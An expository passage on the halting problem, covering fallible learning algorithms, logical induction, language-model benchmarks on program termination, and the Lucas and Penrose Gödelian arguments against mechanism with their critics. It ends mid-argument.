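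Because of the halting problem, a learner that tests a candidate program against an example cannot tell a slow candidate from one that never stops, so it may wait forever for an answer. With a time bound, it can set aside a candidate that runs too long and try the next. The algorithm goes through Turing machines in order of size and proposes the smallest one consistent with what it has seen. Papazov and Flammarion prove their result for functions computed by Turing machines. To extend it to any physical device, they assume that a Turing machine can simulate the device with a limited slowdown.

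The search can take an enormous amount of computation, because it may have to try every machine with *n* states, and the number of such machines grows faster than exponentially in *n*. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no learning algorithm can always succeed with a set of examples whose total size is polynomial in the size of the Turing machine, even if the learner sees everything the machine writes and every move of its head. Their positive theorems show that learning is possible in principle, but a practical learner needs some other way to find good hypotheses early.

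### Degrees of belief as market prices

A learner can also attach a probability to each answer. The usual rules of probability don't help with mathematics, because they require every provable statement to have probability 1 from the start, which would mean finding all the proofs first. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for a reasoner that has not yet had time to find them all.

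"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. Every day one program sets prices, while another adds to a growing list of theorems of some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic. The traders are also programs, and each must work out its trades quickly (in polynomial time). A trader's holdings have a value for each way of labelling statements true or false that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. A trader *exploits* the market if, across these values, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit over time. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits the market.

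For example, suppose that a statement and its negation each cost 45 cents forever. A trader could buy one share of each every day for 90 cents, and exactly one would pay a dollar. The trader would gain ten cents a day at no risk, so these prices violate the criterion. Traders can also exploit subtler patterns, and prices that meet the criterion must eventually reflect every pattern that some fast trader could profit from.

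Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices. On each day it considers a few more traders from a list of all of them, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades cannot make a significant profit. Their theorems on halting include the following:

- Take a sequence of programs that a fast program can generate, and suppose that they all stop. The price on day *n* of "program *n* stops" approaches one dollar, however long the programs take.
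- If the formal system proves for each program in such a sequence that it never stops, the price of "program *n* stops" approaches zero.
- If none of the programs stops but the system may be unable to prove it, the price of "program *n* stops within *f*(*n*) steps" still approaches zero, for any computable function *f*.

The third result comes closest to what a fallible reasoner would want. Even if the function *f* grows so fast that nobody could ever run the programs for that long, the market still comes to assign a very low probability to their halting within that time. It need not assign an equally low probability to their ever halting.

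The theorem on consistency has the same form. For any computable function *f*, the price on day *n* of "this system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than *f*(*n*) symbols" approaches one dollar, where the system is the one that supplies the market with theorems. Each of these statements is provable in principle by checking finitely many proofs, but the prices approach one dollar even if the check has not been done. However, if the system proves neither the full statement of its own consistency nor that statement's negation, the price of the full statement settles strictly between zero and one dollar.

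None of these results shows how soon the prices become good. If someone replaced the prices of the first million days with nonsense, the market would still meet the criterion. Limit learning has the same weakness. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues offered it to prove that such prices can exist. Their work makes it reasonable to speak of well-founded confidence in a statement about halting that nobody has proved, but it doesn't establish how confident anyone should be today.

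### Almost all programs

A fallible learner might also hope that hard cases are rare. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for one standard kind of Turing machine, a program can decide halting on a set containing almost all machines, in the sense that the fraction of *n*-state machines in the set approaches 100% as *n* grows.

Their machines have a tape with a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the run breaks off. Half of all instruction tables send the head left on the first step. For a random table from the other half, each move is independent and equally likely to be left or right as long as the machine keeps entering new states, so the head follows a random walk. Such a walk eventually reaches the end of the tape, and a machine with many states will very probably fall off before it repeats a state. A decider only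 has to run the machine until it falls off, halts or repeats a state, and abstain if it repeats a state.

The theorem is correct, but nearly all the machines it covers crash almost immediately. Hamkins and Miasnikov also point out that the proof depends on the tape having an end, since the head can't fall off a tape that is infinite in both directions.

The result changes if programs are written differently. Suppose that programs are strings of 0s and 1s with a recognisable end, and that the computer ignores anything after the end, as it would a comment. A program of *k* digits then begins 1/2ᵏ of the strings of any greater length. For any decider that is never wrong, there must be some program that runs forever and that the decider fails to recognise whatever ending is added. Otherwise one could detect every program that runs forever by trying endings until the decider recognised it, which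 is impossible. The decider therefore fails on at least a fixed fraction of the strings of every greater length.

A fallible procedure does better here. It runs the program for as many steps as there are ignored digits and answers "runs forever" if the program has not stopped by then. For any one program, it is wrong for only finitely many numbers of ignored digits. Very long programs account for only a small fraction of the strings, so the fraction it gets wrong approaches zero as the strings get longer. This achieves little, though, because most of the success comes from short programs followed by many ignored digits. Which programs are typical also depends on how one writes them down, and the programs that people want to check are not random strings.

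### Language models on programs that people wrote

Tests on real and realistic code are more informative. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, a contest for tools that prove facts about programs. About two thirds of the programs stop on all inputs. Each model had to classify each program as always stopping, able to run forever, or unknown. For a program that can run forever, the model also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of a path through the program that ends in a loop. A separate tool checked the witness.

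The contest's scoring penalises mistakes heavily. A correct "always stops" earns 2 points, and a correct "can run forever" earns 1, but only if the witness passes the check. "Unknown" scores 0. A wrong "can run forever" loses 16 points, and a wrong "always stops" loses 32. An answer is therefore worth giving only if the model is more than about 94% sure of it, even when its witness would pass. Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers for each program and scored both single answers and a vote, which counted as "unknown" unless ten answers agreed.

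| System | Single answer | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3 | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The highest possible score was 4,079. Among the verification tools in the contest, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. With voting, the two best models, both from 2025, scored between PROTON and UAutomizer. The comparison is only approximate, because the models used different and generally more expensive computing and faced a stricter check on witnesses. The contest accepts a witness if any of several checkers accepts it.

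The vote helped the weaker models most. Qwen3 gained more than 2,600 points by abstaining on the 23% of programs where its answers disagreed. So a system that makes mistakes can become much more dependable by learning when not to answer, though no program can do this perfectly.

The models were much worse at giving reasons. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, its witness passed the check only 41% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. The witness format may be part of the problem. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked instead for a formula describing the inputs that make the program run forever, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an exactly correct one in 87% of attempts, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 programs that needed formulas with products or squares, its formulas were correct in 77% of attempts. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and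 GPT-5 made many of its mistakes on programs that run several threads at once.

Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *CWM*, had reported a similar result on programs translated into Python. The models CWM and Qwen3 both answered correctly about 94% of the time when they reasoned first. The researchers had designed the test expecting termination to be difficult because it is undecidable, but undecidability is a worst-case result, and the programs in a particular test can still be easy.

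One can also combine a fallible guesser with a reliable checker. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls in every round of a loop and cannot fall forever. One of their examples is a loop that runs while *x* is positive and in each round subtracts *y* from *x*, then adds 1 to *y*. If *y* starts negative, *x* grows at first, and no single formula of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* is a ranking function. But −*y* falls in every round until *y* is positive, and from then on *x* does, so the loop stops (provided the numbers never grow too large for the computer to store).

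The RAINFALL system checks that the model has not altered the program, that its proposal covers everything a proof needs, and that the claims in it are true. If a check fails, the system sends the model the reason and requests another proposal. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it proved that 333 of 358 programs stop, 22 more than the latest version of PROTON, and returned "unknown" for the rest. As long as its checker is correct, the model's mistakes only waste time and the system never gives a wrong answer, so there will always be some programs it cannot decide. All 358 programs stop, so the test doesn't show how the system handles programs that run forever.

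Both sets of programs have known answers, which probably makes them easier than programs nobody has classified. In *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues tried an AI system on six-state Turing machines that the busy beaver community had not settled. The system, based on Google's Gemini models, simulates a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, conjectures rules that compress many steps into one, and then proves the rules in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. It found and proved exact rules for eleven machines with no previously published analysis. The rules are similar to those of Antihydra, so each machine stops if and only if a certain sequence of numbers reaches a particular form. It is still unknown whether any of the eleven stops.

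## Lucas's argument that no machine equals the mind

Lucas claimed that people can see the truth of a Gödel sentence where a machine cannot. Turing had already answered a similar argument, which he called the mathematical objection, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Theorems like Gödel's show that every machine fails on some questions, and the objection depends on the assumption that people have no such limit. Turing replied that nobody had proved this assumption. He added that people often give wrong answers, and that a person who answers a question that one machine cannot has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine, since another machine may be able to answer it.

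### A way to refute one machine at a time

Lucas first read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959. In the published version, *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961), the argument has roughly these steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and initial assumptions. One can write these down as rules of inference and axioms, so the statements that the machine can "produce as being true" are the theorems of a formal system.
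2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, because minds can. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and a mind does not assert just anything.
3. Gödel's procedure then gives a formula that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A rational being who follows Gödel's argument, standing outside the system, can see that the formula is true.
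5. The mind can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so this machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

A machine that makes random choices is still subject to Lucas's argument. Lucas allows it to choose only among steps that its rules permit, and the formal system already includes all of those steps.

This conclusion covers only one machine. To extend it to all machines, Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a definite machine. Lucas produces that machine's Gödel sentence, the mechanist may offer a better machine, and Lucas does the same again. In a 1990 talk, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he called this a schema for disproofs rather than a single knock-down proof. The schema combines a strict refutation of each machine with a "hand-waving positive argument" that such a refutation will always be available.

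This answers Turing's remark about petty triumphs. Lucas claims that minds differ from each machine, not that they are better than all machines together, so a single trivial difference from each machine is enough. Turing's main reply is harder to answer, because step 4 assumes that people can always see that the sentence is true.

### Whether anyone knows that the machine is consistent

Hilary Putnam objected to step 4 when Lucas first described the argument to him in Princeton. The machine can prove the conditional statement from the first section, that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To go further than the machine and conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent.

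Lucas replied that people can have good reasons to believe a system consistent without proving it inside the system. His example in *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), a talk from 1996, is Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic. Lucas admits that such a proof relies on wider principles that must be consistent themselves, though for Peano arithmetic this is a small worry.

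However, Lucas needs to know that whatever machine the mechanist names is consistent, and experts have not always been able to tell whether a new system is. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) gives the example of another of Quine's systems, the set theory NF, whose consistency Krajewski still regarded as an open question. Quine published it in 1937, and Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked proof of its consistency only in 2024. For 87 years, logicians could reason about NF from outside the system, but this did not allow them to see that its Gödel sentence was true.

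Lucas's other, cleverer reply is to ask the mechanist whether the proposed machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, the machine is inconsistent, and Lucas rejects it as a model of the mind. If it cannot, there is at least one sentence it does not prove, so it is consistent, and Lucas can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. He compares this to a pair of university examinations, in which every machine fails one or the other.

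The reasoning is valid, but it relies on the mechanist to say whether the machine is consistent. A machine given the same information could draw the same conclusion, because it can already prove the conditional. The mechanist may also not know whether the machine is consistent. Lucas says that such a mechanist has not done the necessary homework, but no program can determine for every machine whether it is consistent, and a person may be unable to determine it for this one. Lucas rightly says that people can sometimes tell, but his argument requires them to tell for a machine that can prove everything they can, which is probably the hardest case.

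### Inconsistent minds and machines that correct themselves

People certainly contradict themselves, so they may be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not use that sentence to show that the mind differs from such a machine.

Lucas answers that human contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. When people notice that two of their claims conflict, they withdraw one, while an inconsistent machine would go on to prove any statement. He also considers a machine with a rule for hiding its contradictions, for example by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. Such a machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely for convenience, and Lucas thinks that a rational mind does not work like this.

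The mind might still contain a contradiction so deep that nobody has found it. Early set theory seemed obvious to mathematicians until they discovered that it was inconsistent. Lucas conceded in 1990 that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against this possibility. But he argued that a mechanist who accepts it gives up on reason, and so cannot offer a rational case for mechanism. This seems too strong, because a person whose beliefs contain a remote contradiction can still reason well about most things, as mathematicians did before they discovered the paradoxes of set theory.

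The reply about slips is reasonable, but it creates another difficulty for Lucas, because machines can also correct their mistakes. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine either chooses at random or follows rules, and that Gödel's method applies to any rules. He wrote that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results".

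The program `g` from the previous section is a counterexample. It answers "runs forever" unless and until the program under test stops. A Gödel sentence like G states that a certain program never stops, so `g` settles on the right answer about the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the set of answers that `g` settles on, because no program can list exactly those answers. It also does not apply to the set of all answers that `g` prints, because that set includes contradictions.

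If Lucas ignores the mistakes that people later correct, he should do the same for machines, and then some very simple machines never miss a Gödel sentence. He could fairly object that `g` has no reason for its answers. But then minds would differ from machines in having reasons, and Gödel's theorem does not show that machines cannot have reasons.

### A program that nobody can identify

One has to know a machine's program to construct its Gödel sentence. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that if people are machines, their program may be too complicated for them to recognise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that the most that follows is that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does but people cannot understand its specification. The logician Emil Post had reached a similar view by 1941, holding that the theorems show only that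 "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can".

Lucas thought this made mechanism empty. A mechanist who presents a closed box and refuses to describe its contents has given no reason to think it contains a machine. Lucas insisted that if he is a machine, he must be "a particular definite machine", and that it must in principle be possible to know which one. If the program is very long, he could ask other mathematicians to help him work out the Gödel sentence, as the philosopher Michael Dummett suggested at the 1959 meeting, and he could use computers.

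Help of this kind deals with the program's length, but not with whether the program is consistent. Lucas also moves too quickly from "definite" to "knowable". Even if there is a definite set of mathematical theorems that a particular brain could eventually produce, it does not follow that anyone can find out which theorems are in it. Lucas can fairly object that a mechanist who cannot name the program has no theory of how the mind works. But mechanism could still be true, since it requires only that some machine matches the mind. Gödel gave Benacerraf's conclusion a more exact form, as a choice between two alternatives.

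### A sentence for Lucas, and a finite life

Whiteley (1962) called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in a reply that borrowed Lucas's title, *Minds, Machines and Godel*. He offered a sentence that limits Lucas in the way a Gödel sentence limits a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it and is consistent, it is false. If he cannot consistently assert it, it is a truth that everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

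The sentence alone does not show that Lucas is a machine. He claims only to differ from each machine, and different things can share a kind of limitation. The sentence is also not a statement of arithmetic, and it resembles paradoxes such as "this statement is false", which Gödel's construction avoids. Still, it makes step 4 less convincing. The ability to see a truth that someone else cannot assert may come merely from being a different individual, and a machine can have that advantage over a person. The important question is whether there is a sentence of arithmetic that Lucas cannot establish. If he were a consistent machine, there would be one, and he would have no special way of noticing it.

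David Boyer objected in 1983 that a person produces only finitely many outputs in a lifetime, so after Lucas's death a machine could reproduce everything he ever said or wrote. Lucas agreed that "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me", but he meant his argument to be about what a living person could do, including things the person has not done yet.

Lucas has the stronger position in this exchange. Mechanism concerns an idealised mind because it would be trivially true of actual lives. But his reply means that he cannot rely on his actual achievements. He needs an argument that what he could have proved with unlimited time, which nobody can observe, goes beyond the output of every machine.

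### Adding the Gödel sentence to the machine

The natural response to a missing sentence is to add it. Suppose that the mechanist starts with Peano arithmetic (PA). Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, Con(PA), and PA itself can prove the equivalence, so either will do. The first few machines then correspond to these systems:

- PA₀ is PA.
- PA₁ is PA₀ together with Con(PA₀).
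- PA₂ is PA₁ together with Con(PA₁), and so on.

Each system proves the consistency of the one before it but not its own. Since the additions follow a simple rule, a single program can make all of them, using what Lucas calls a "Gödelizing operator". The resulting system is PA plus Con(PAₙ) for every whole number *n*. Logicians call it PA_ω, where ω is the first infinite *ordinal*. Ordinals number the positions in a series, including positions that come after infinitely many others.

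PA_ω is still a formal system, so if it is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA_ω). Adding that statement gives PA_ω+1, repeating the step gives PA_ω+2, and infinitely many more steps give PA_ω+ω. The series continues, and there is always another Gödel sentence. Lucas concluded that a person can always go one step further than the latest machine.

The difficulty is in describing the infinite stages. To continue beyond infinitely many systems, one needs a program that lists their axioms, and different programs can list the same axioms. Turing studied such series, which he called ordinal logics, in 1939, hoping to escape incompleteness. The following program illustrates what he found, using the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture described in the first section. Con(s) is the statement that the axioms printed by `s` are consistent, and `s` can construct this statement from its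 own text.

```
program s:
    print the axioms of PA one by one, and in between,
    for n = 0, 1, 2, ...
        if the Goldbach search has not stopped within n steps,
            print Con(PAn)
        else print Con(s)
```

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the search never stops, and `s` prints exactly the axioms of PA_ω. If the conjecture is false, `s` eventually prints Con(s). The system then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA can prove that if the Goldbach search stops, the axioms printed by `s` are inconsistent. Anyone who adds Con(s) to these axioms can therefore prove in one line that the search never stops, and so that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

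Turing used the same trick to prove that, for any program that never stops, a series of this kind contains a proof of that fact as early as position ω + 1, provided that one chooses the right description of the earlier stages. Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that if one adds a stronger principle at each stage (roughly, that whatever the previous system proves about the whole numbers is true), some series of descriptions leads to every truth of arithmetic.

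These theorems do not give anyone a way to discover new truths. To know that `s` is a correct description of PA_ω, one already has to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true. A mechanical rule cannot pick out the correct descriptions either. If a program listed all the correct ones and no others, another program could list everything the corresponding systems prove. That list would include every true statement that a program runs forever, so halting would be decidable.

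Turing thought that recognising a correct description takes intuition, and that a good system of logic should show clearly where it relies on intuition. Lucas agreed, and claimed that people can keep inventing names for new ordinals through ingenuity. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted this. Church and Kleene had shown that no program can name all the ordinals such a series needs, and Hofstadter suggested that people might eventually run out of names too.

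Lucas replied that Hofstadter was assuming that the mind has the same limits as a machine, which is the point in dispute. His objection is fair, but he has no evidence that the mind lacks those limits. People have invented many names for ordinals, and once they have explained the rules for using them, a program can follow the same rules. Nobody has shown that people can keep inventing names beyond those any program could produce.

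Lucas also replied that only the mechanist has to name the difficult ordinals. The person just takes the next step, which he called "always an easy, unproblematic step". The program `s` is a counterexample. If the mechanist proposes `s`, the next step is to assert Con(s), and a person who knows that Con(s) is true can prove Goldbach's conjecture at once. Lucas could refuse to consider `s` until the mechanist guarantees that it is consistent, but then he would again depend on the mechanist's knowledge.

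Lucas cannot simply assert the Gödel sentence of every machine that anyone names. A program can construct these sentences as well as he can, and for an inconsistent machine the sentence is false. Krajewski proves that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically becomes inconsistent. Lucas therefore has to choose which machines to answer, and he says that people can "get the hang" of this without following a rule. People may well be able to choose correctly in many cases, but his argument requires them to do so for every machine that might match them.

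### Lewis's two objections

In the 1969 paper *Lucas against Mechanism* (reprinted in 2003), the philosopher David Lewis describes what Lucas would have to be able to do for his argument to work. Lewis defines *Lucas arithmetic* as everything that follows from the Peano axioms by ordinary logic and one extra rule. The rule lets a reasoner who has established every sentence in some machine's output infer that the output is consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because a set of true sentences is always consistent.

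No machine produces exactly Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the rule would add the statement that the machine's output is consistent, which would make that output inconsistent. But if the Peano axioms are true, Lucas arithmetic contains only truths, so it is consistent. Therefore, if Lucas can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he is not a machine. Lewis agrees with Lucas up to this point, but sees no reason to believe that Lucas can produce all of it.

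Unlike proofs in a formal system, proofs in Lucas arithmetic can be infinitely long, because a machine can have infinitely many outputs. No machine can check even all the finite proofs, because it would have to determine whether a given set of sentences is another machine's whole output. For example, a machine might print one sentence, run some program, and print a second sentence if that program stops. The first sentence is its whole output if and only if the program never stops, so a general method of checking proofs would solve the halting problem.

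If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every axiom that the program `s` prints belongs to Lucas arithmetic, so the extra rule adds Con(s), which implies the conjecture. Similarly, for every program that runs forever, Lucas arithmetic has a theorem saying that it never halts. Someone who could recognise all the theorems of Lucas arithmetic could therefore solve the halting problem. Lucas can go beyond Peano arithmetic, but Lewis points out that a machine can too.

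Lucas accepted much of this in a 1970 reply, *Lucas against Mechanism: a rejoinder* (2003). He conceded that "no mind can produce the whole of Lucas arithmetic". But he needs only one theorem against each machine, and he knows which one to produce because the mechanist has to name the machine first.

Lewis (1979), in *Lucas against Mechanism II*, then examined the order of the exchange between Lucas and the mechanist. If Lucas says something new when a mechanist accuses him of being machine M, his output depends on the accusation. A machine's output can also depend on its input. So if Lucas is M, one has to distinguish what M produces without any accusation from what it produces after it is accused of being M. The sentence Lucas gives in reply could be about either output.

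Suppose the sentence states that M's output without an accusation is consistent. If Lucas is M, that output is ordinary human arithmetic, so he has good reason to think the sentence is true. But M can produce the sentence after the accusation without contradiction, because the sentence is only about what M produces without one.

Suppose instead that the sentence states that M's output *after* the accusation is consistent. That output includes the sentence itself. If Lucas is M, the second incompleteness theorem implies that the output is inconsistent and the sentence is false. To show that the sentence is true, he would have to assume that everything he says after the accusation is true, including this sentence. He has not refuted the claim that he is M in either case.

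This seems to be the most damaging objection to the argument as a game, because Lewis accepts the rules Lucas insisted on. Lucas claimed in 1961 that a machine cannot take its own performance into account without becoming a different machine, the old one with a new part. But a program that reads the description of any machine and prints a sentence about that machine's consistency can do the same with its own description, without any change to its instructions.

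## Penrose's two arguments from mathematical insight

Lucas's argument assumed that people could see that whatever machine a mechanist named was consistent. Roger Penrose tried to argue without that assumption. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he argued from Gödel's theorem that mathematical understanding is not computation. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he defended that argument at length and added a new one, which does not require anyone to inspect a machine.

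In a reply to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) recalled how he came to this view. As a graduate student in Cambridge in the early 1950s, he probably thought of the mind much as strong supporters of AI do, and it disturbed him that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason in principle. A lecture course on logic persuaded him that Gödel had instead proved that people can go beyond any system of rules, "so long as those rules could themselves be trusted". Most of the dispute is about that condition.

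### Procedures that people know to be sound

Penrose works with what he calls P-sentences, which are statements that a particular program never stops on a particular input. Gödel sentences are P-sentences, and Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to one.

Suppose mathematicians use a sound procedure A to establish P-sentences. The method used to build `d` in the first section then produces a program that never stops on its own text, although A does not establish this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work out that the program never stops. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths with "a knowably sound algorithm".

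Even Penrose's critics accept this argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, called the conclusion correct but harmless to AI. The conclusion is compatible with mechanism if the procedure that mathematicians follow is unsound, or if it is sound but nobody can recognise that it is. Penrose spent most of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* trying to rule out both possibilities.

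### Mistakes and "unassailable" belief

Mathematicians make mistakes, so no sound procedure produces everything they assert. Penrose therefore considers only their *unassailable* beliefs, which they regard as established beyond doubt. He imagines robot mathematicians that mark such assertions with a star. The robots may still make mistakes, but they can correct them by their own standards.

McDermott asked what the star corresponds to in real mathematics. It can't be publication in a good journal. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out the error in print only in 1890. Waiting a century before awarding the star would not be enough either, because some errors have lasted longer. McDermott could not see how unassailability could be both informal and guaranteed accurate, as Penrose wanted.

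Penrose replied that this combination is his whole point. If people can guarantee that some rules are sound, they can also guarantee that the Gödel sentence of those rules is true, though the rules don't yield it. He concluded that no set of rules could capture what people can guarantee. He added that errors presuppose an ideal standard of correctness, and that mathematicians can normally tell, given enough time, whether an argument meets it. He warned that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is fundamentally unsound puts the rest of science in doubt.

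The reply makes the ideal more precise, but it also separates it from actual people. Penrose granted that it might seem reasonable to think of mathematicians as entirely computational beings who strive for a noncomputable standard. He then asked how such beings could have access to that standard at all.

The program `g` answers "runs forever" until the program under test stops, and then it changes its answer. It approaches an uncomputable standard by correcting itself, so self-correction alone is not evidence that mathematicians do something no machine can. This is only a partial reply to Penrose, because mathematicians often have insight into why their answers are right, and `g` has none.

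McDermott had another objection to the idea that unassailable beliefs must form a sound system. A computer follows its instructions consistently even if it prints contradictions. He imagined a program that replies "P and not-P" to every statement P. Its output is contradictory, but an exact description of its states is not. If somebody showed him a program that reproduced his own thinking, he would have no reason to believe all of its conclusions. Penrose replies that his argument concerns an ideal of proof shared by the mathematical community, not one person's "personal algorithm". That is fair, but a mechanist who is interested in actual brains can then accept that the ideal is uncomputable.

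### A sound procedure that nobody can recognise

The other possibility is that human reasoning follows a sound formal system F, a set of axioms and rules of inference whose soundness people cannot see. Penrose objects that if F captures human reasoning, people can see that its axioms are true, and he finds it implausible that they rely on rules they regard as "fundamentally dubious". True axioms and valid rules produce only truths, so people could recognise F as sound, which the argument about A rules out.

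The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that a computation that does what a brain does might instead be a neuron-by-neuron simulation that takes in a statement, runs for a while and prints "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules that prove the same statements the program accepts, but the result is no easier to understand. One of the rules might amount to "run the whole simulation and accept its answer", and judging whether that rule is valid is as hard as judging the whole brain. People in this case need not find their own reasoning dubious, even though they can't analyse the process that produces it.

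Chalmers thinks that even a tidy, logic-based machine might escape Penrose's argument. Everyday mathematical methods are easy to check, but the argument requires people to keep going through the series of systems described in the previous section, where each system adds the Gödel sentence of the one before. Near the limit of their ability, people might use a complicated rule correctly without being able to see why it is valid.

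People might instead find F by studying the brain. If they know that they are sound and learn that F captures their reasoning, they can infer that F is sound. Chalmers answers that this inference uses outside information. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove by itself, so there is no contradiction if a reasoner that works by F learns from laboratory research that F is consistent. Penrose would need people to identify F by introspection alone, and there is no reason to think they can.

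In 1996 Penrose explained that he had never called such an F logically impossible, only far-fetched. One of his reasons is that natural selection is unlikely to have produced F. People can apply Gödel's procedure to set theory, so F would have to give right answers that go beyond the standard axioms, an ability that was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks selection more likely favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics.

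That may well be how mathematics became possible, but it does not help decide the question. A general capacity to reason could be computational and still have uses that evolution never selected for. Penrose argues that his argument about A would apply to a simple computational capacity, but it would apply only if people could see that the capacity was sound.

His other reason concerns AI. Even if nobody could understand a finished robot mathematician, its builders would know the mechanisms that produced it, including random inputs and learning by artificial neural networks. In principle, one could use those mechanisms to write down a single formal system that proves every starred assertion such robots would make.

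But someone can know a program without knowing that it is sound. The program `s` in the previous section is only a few lines long, yet nobody can tell whether its axioms are consistent without settling Goldbach's conjecture. Penrose tries to address this problem with safeguards. He argues that errors among starred assertions should be rare and random, so one could run many copies of the robots and keep only the assertions that most of them agree on. McDermott objects that a robot might need colleagues, teachers and a whole environment to do mathematics, and that nobody could be sure a simulation of all this produced only truths.

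Penrose complained that his critics had ignored a later step, in which he reduced the problem to a finite set of assertions. He thought it would take a "conspiracy" for every computable safeguard to fail on a finite set. But they do not all fail, because for any finite set, some program contains a list of the false assertions and removes exactly those. The difficulty is knowing which program it is. Similarly, either a program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" correctly answers a single halting question, but we may not know which.

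### Feferman on the logic and on mathematical practice

In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman found several mistakes in the logical parts of *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose sometimes used "sound" to mean that a system proves no false P-sentence, and sometimes to mean that it proves no false statement of arithmetic at all. For systems with enough arithmetic, the weaker sense is equivalent to consistency. If such a system proved that a program never stops when in fact it does, the system could also prove that the program stops by checking its finite run, and would contradict itself.

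The difference matters when one adds a Gödel sentence. Penrose had written that if F is consistent, it stays consistent after this addition. Feferman's counterexample takes F to be Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, F is consistent. Now add the true statement that F is consistent. Since F includes Peano arithmetic, this implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. So adding a true statement can make a consistent system inconsistent if the system already contains a falsehood. To keep adding Gödel sentences safely, one has to know more about a system than that it is consistent.

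Penrose had also confused consistency with a stronger property called ω-consistency, and wrongly treated the statement that a system is ω-consistent as a P-sentence. He accepted the corrections and changed the notation in later printings. Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined Penrose's conclusions.

Feferman mainly doubted that mathematicians follow a procedure. A machine that lists the theorems of a formal system goes through proofs one by one until it finds the right one, and he called it ridiculous to think that mathematicians work like this. They find proofs through a mixture of rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, for which there is no general formula. A proof can be checked step by step only after it has been found. Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction.

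This description of mathematical work is surely right, but it doesn't refute mechanism, which concerns only what minds and machines can establish. A machine could also find its proofs by guessing and checking. The description does, however, make it less natural to suppose that mathematicians use a system F that they could examine.

Feferman also questioned how people come to accept a Gödel sentence. Penrose thinks they understand what a system is about, see that all its axioms are true, and infer that it is consistent. But logicians sometimes prove a system consistent by relating it to another that they have better reason to trust, without relying on the existence of the infinite sets the original system describes. Penrose replied that he needs only P-sentences, and that even people who doubt that large infinite sets exist agree that a program either stops or does not. His reply deals with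 the worry about infinite sets, but not with Feferman's point that trust in a system can come from an ordinary proof, carried out in another system, that a machine could also find.

### Supposing that I am F

Penrose considered his new argument the central one in *Shadows of the Mind*, and was puzzled that only Chalmers among the nine critics discussed it in detail. He presents part of it as a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its maker. The robot learns how it was built, concludes that it could not have come about in this way unless God had planted an algorithm in it through chance events, and then goes mad.

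The argument can be stated briefly without the robot. Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to people in principle.

1. Suppose that I am F.
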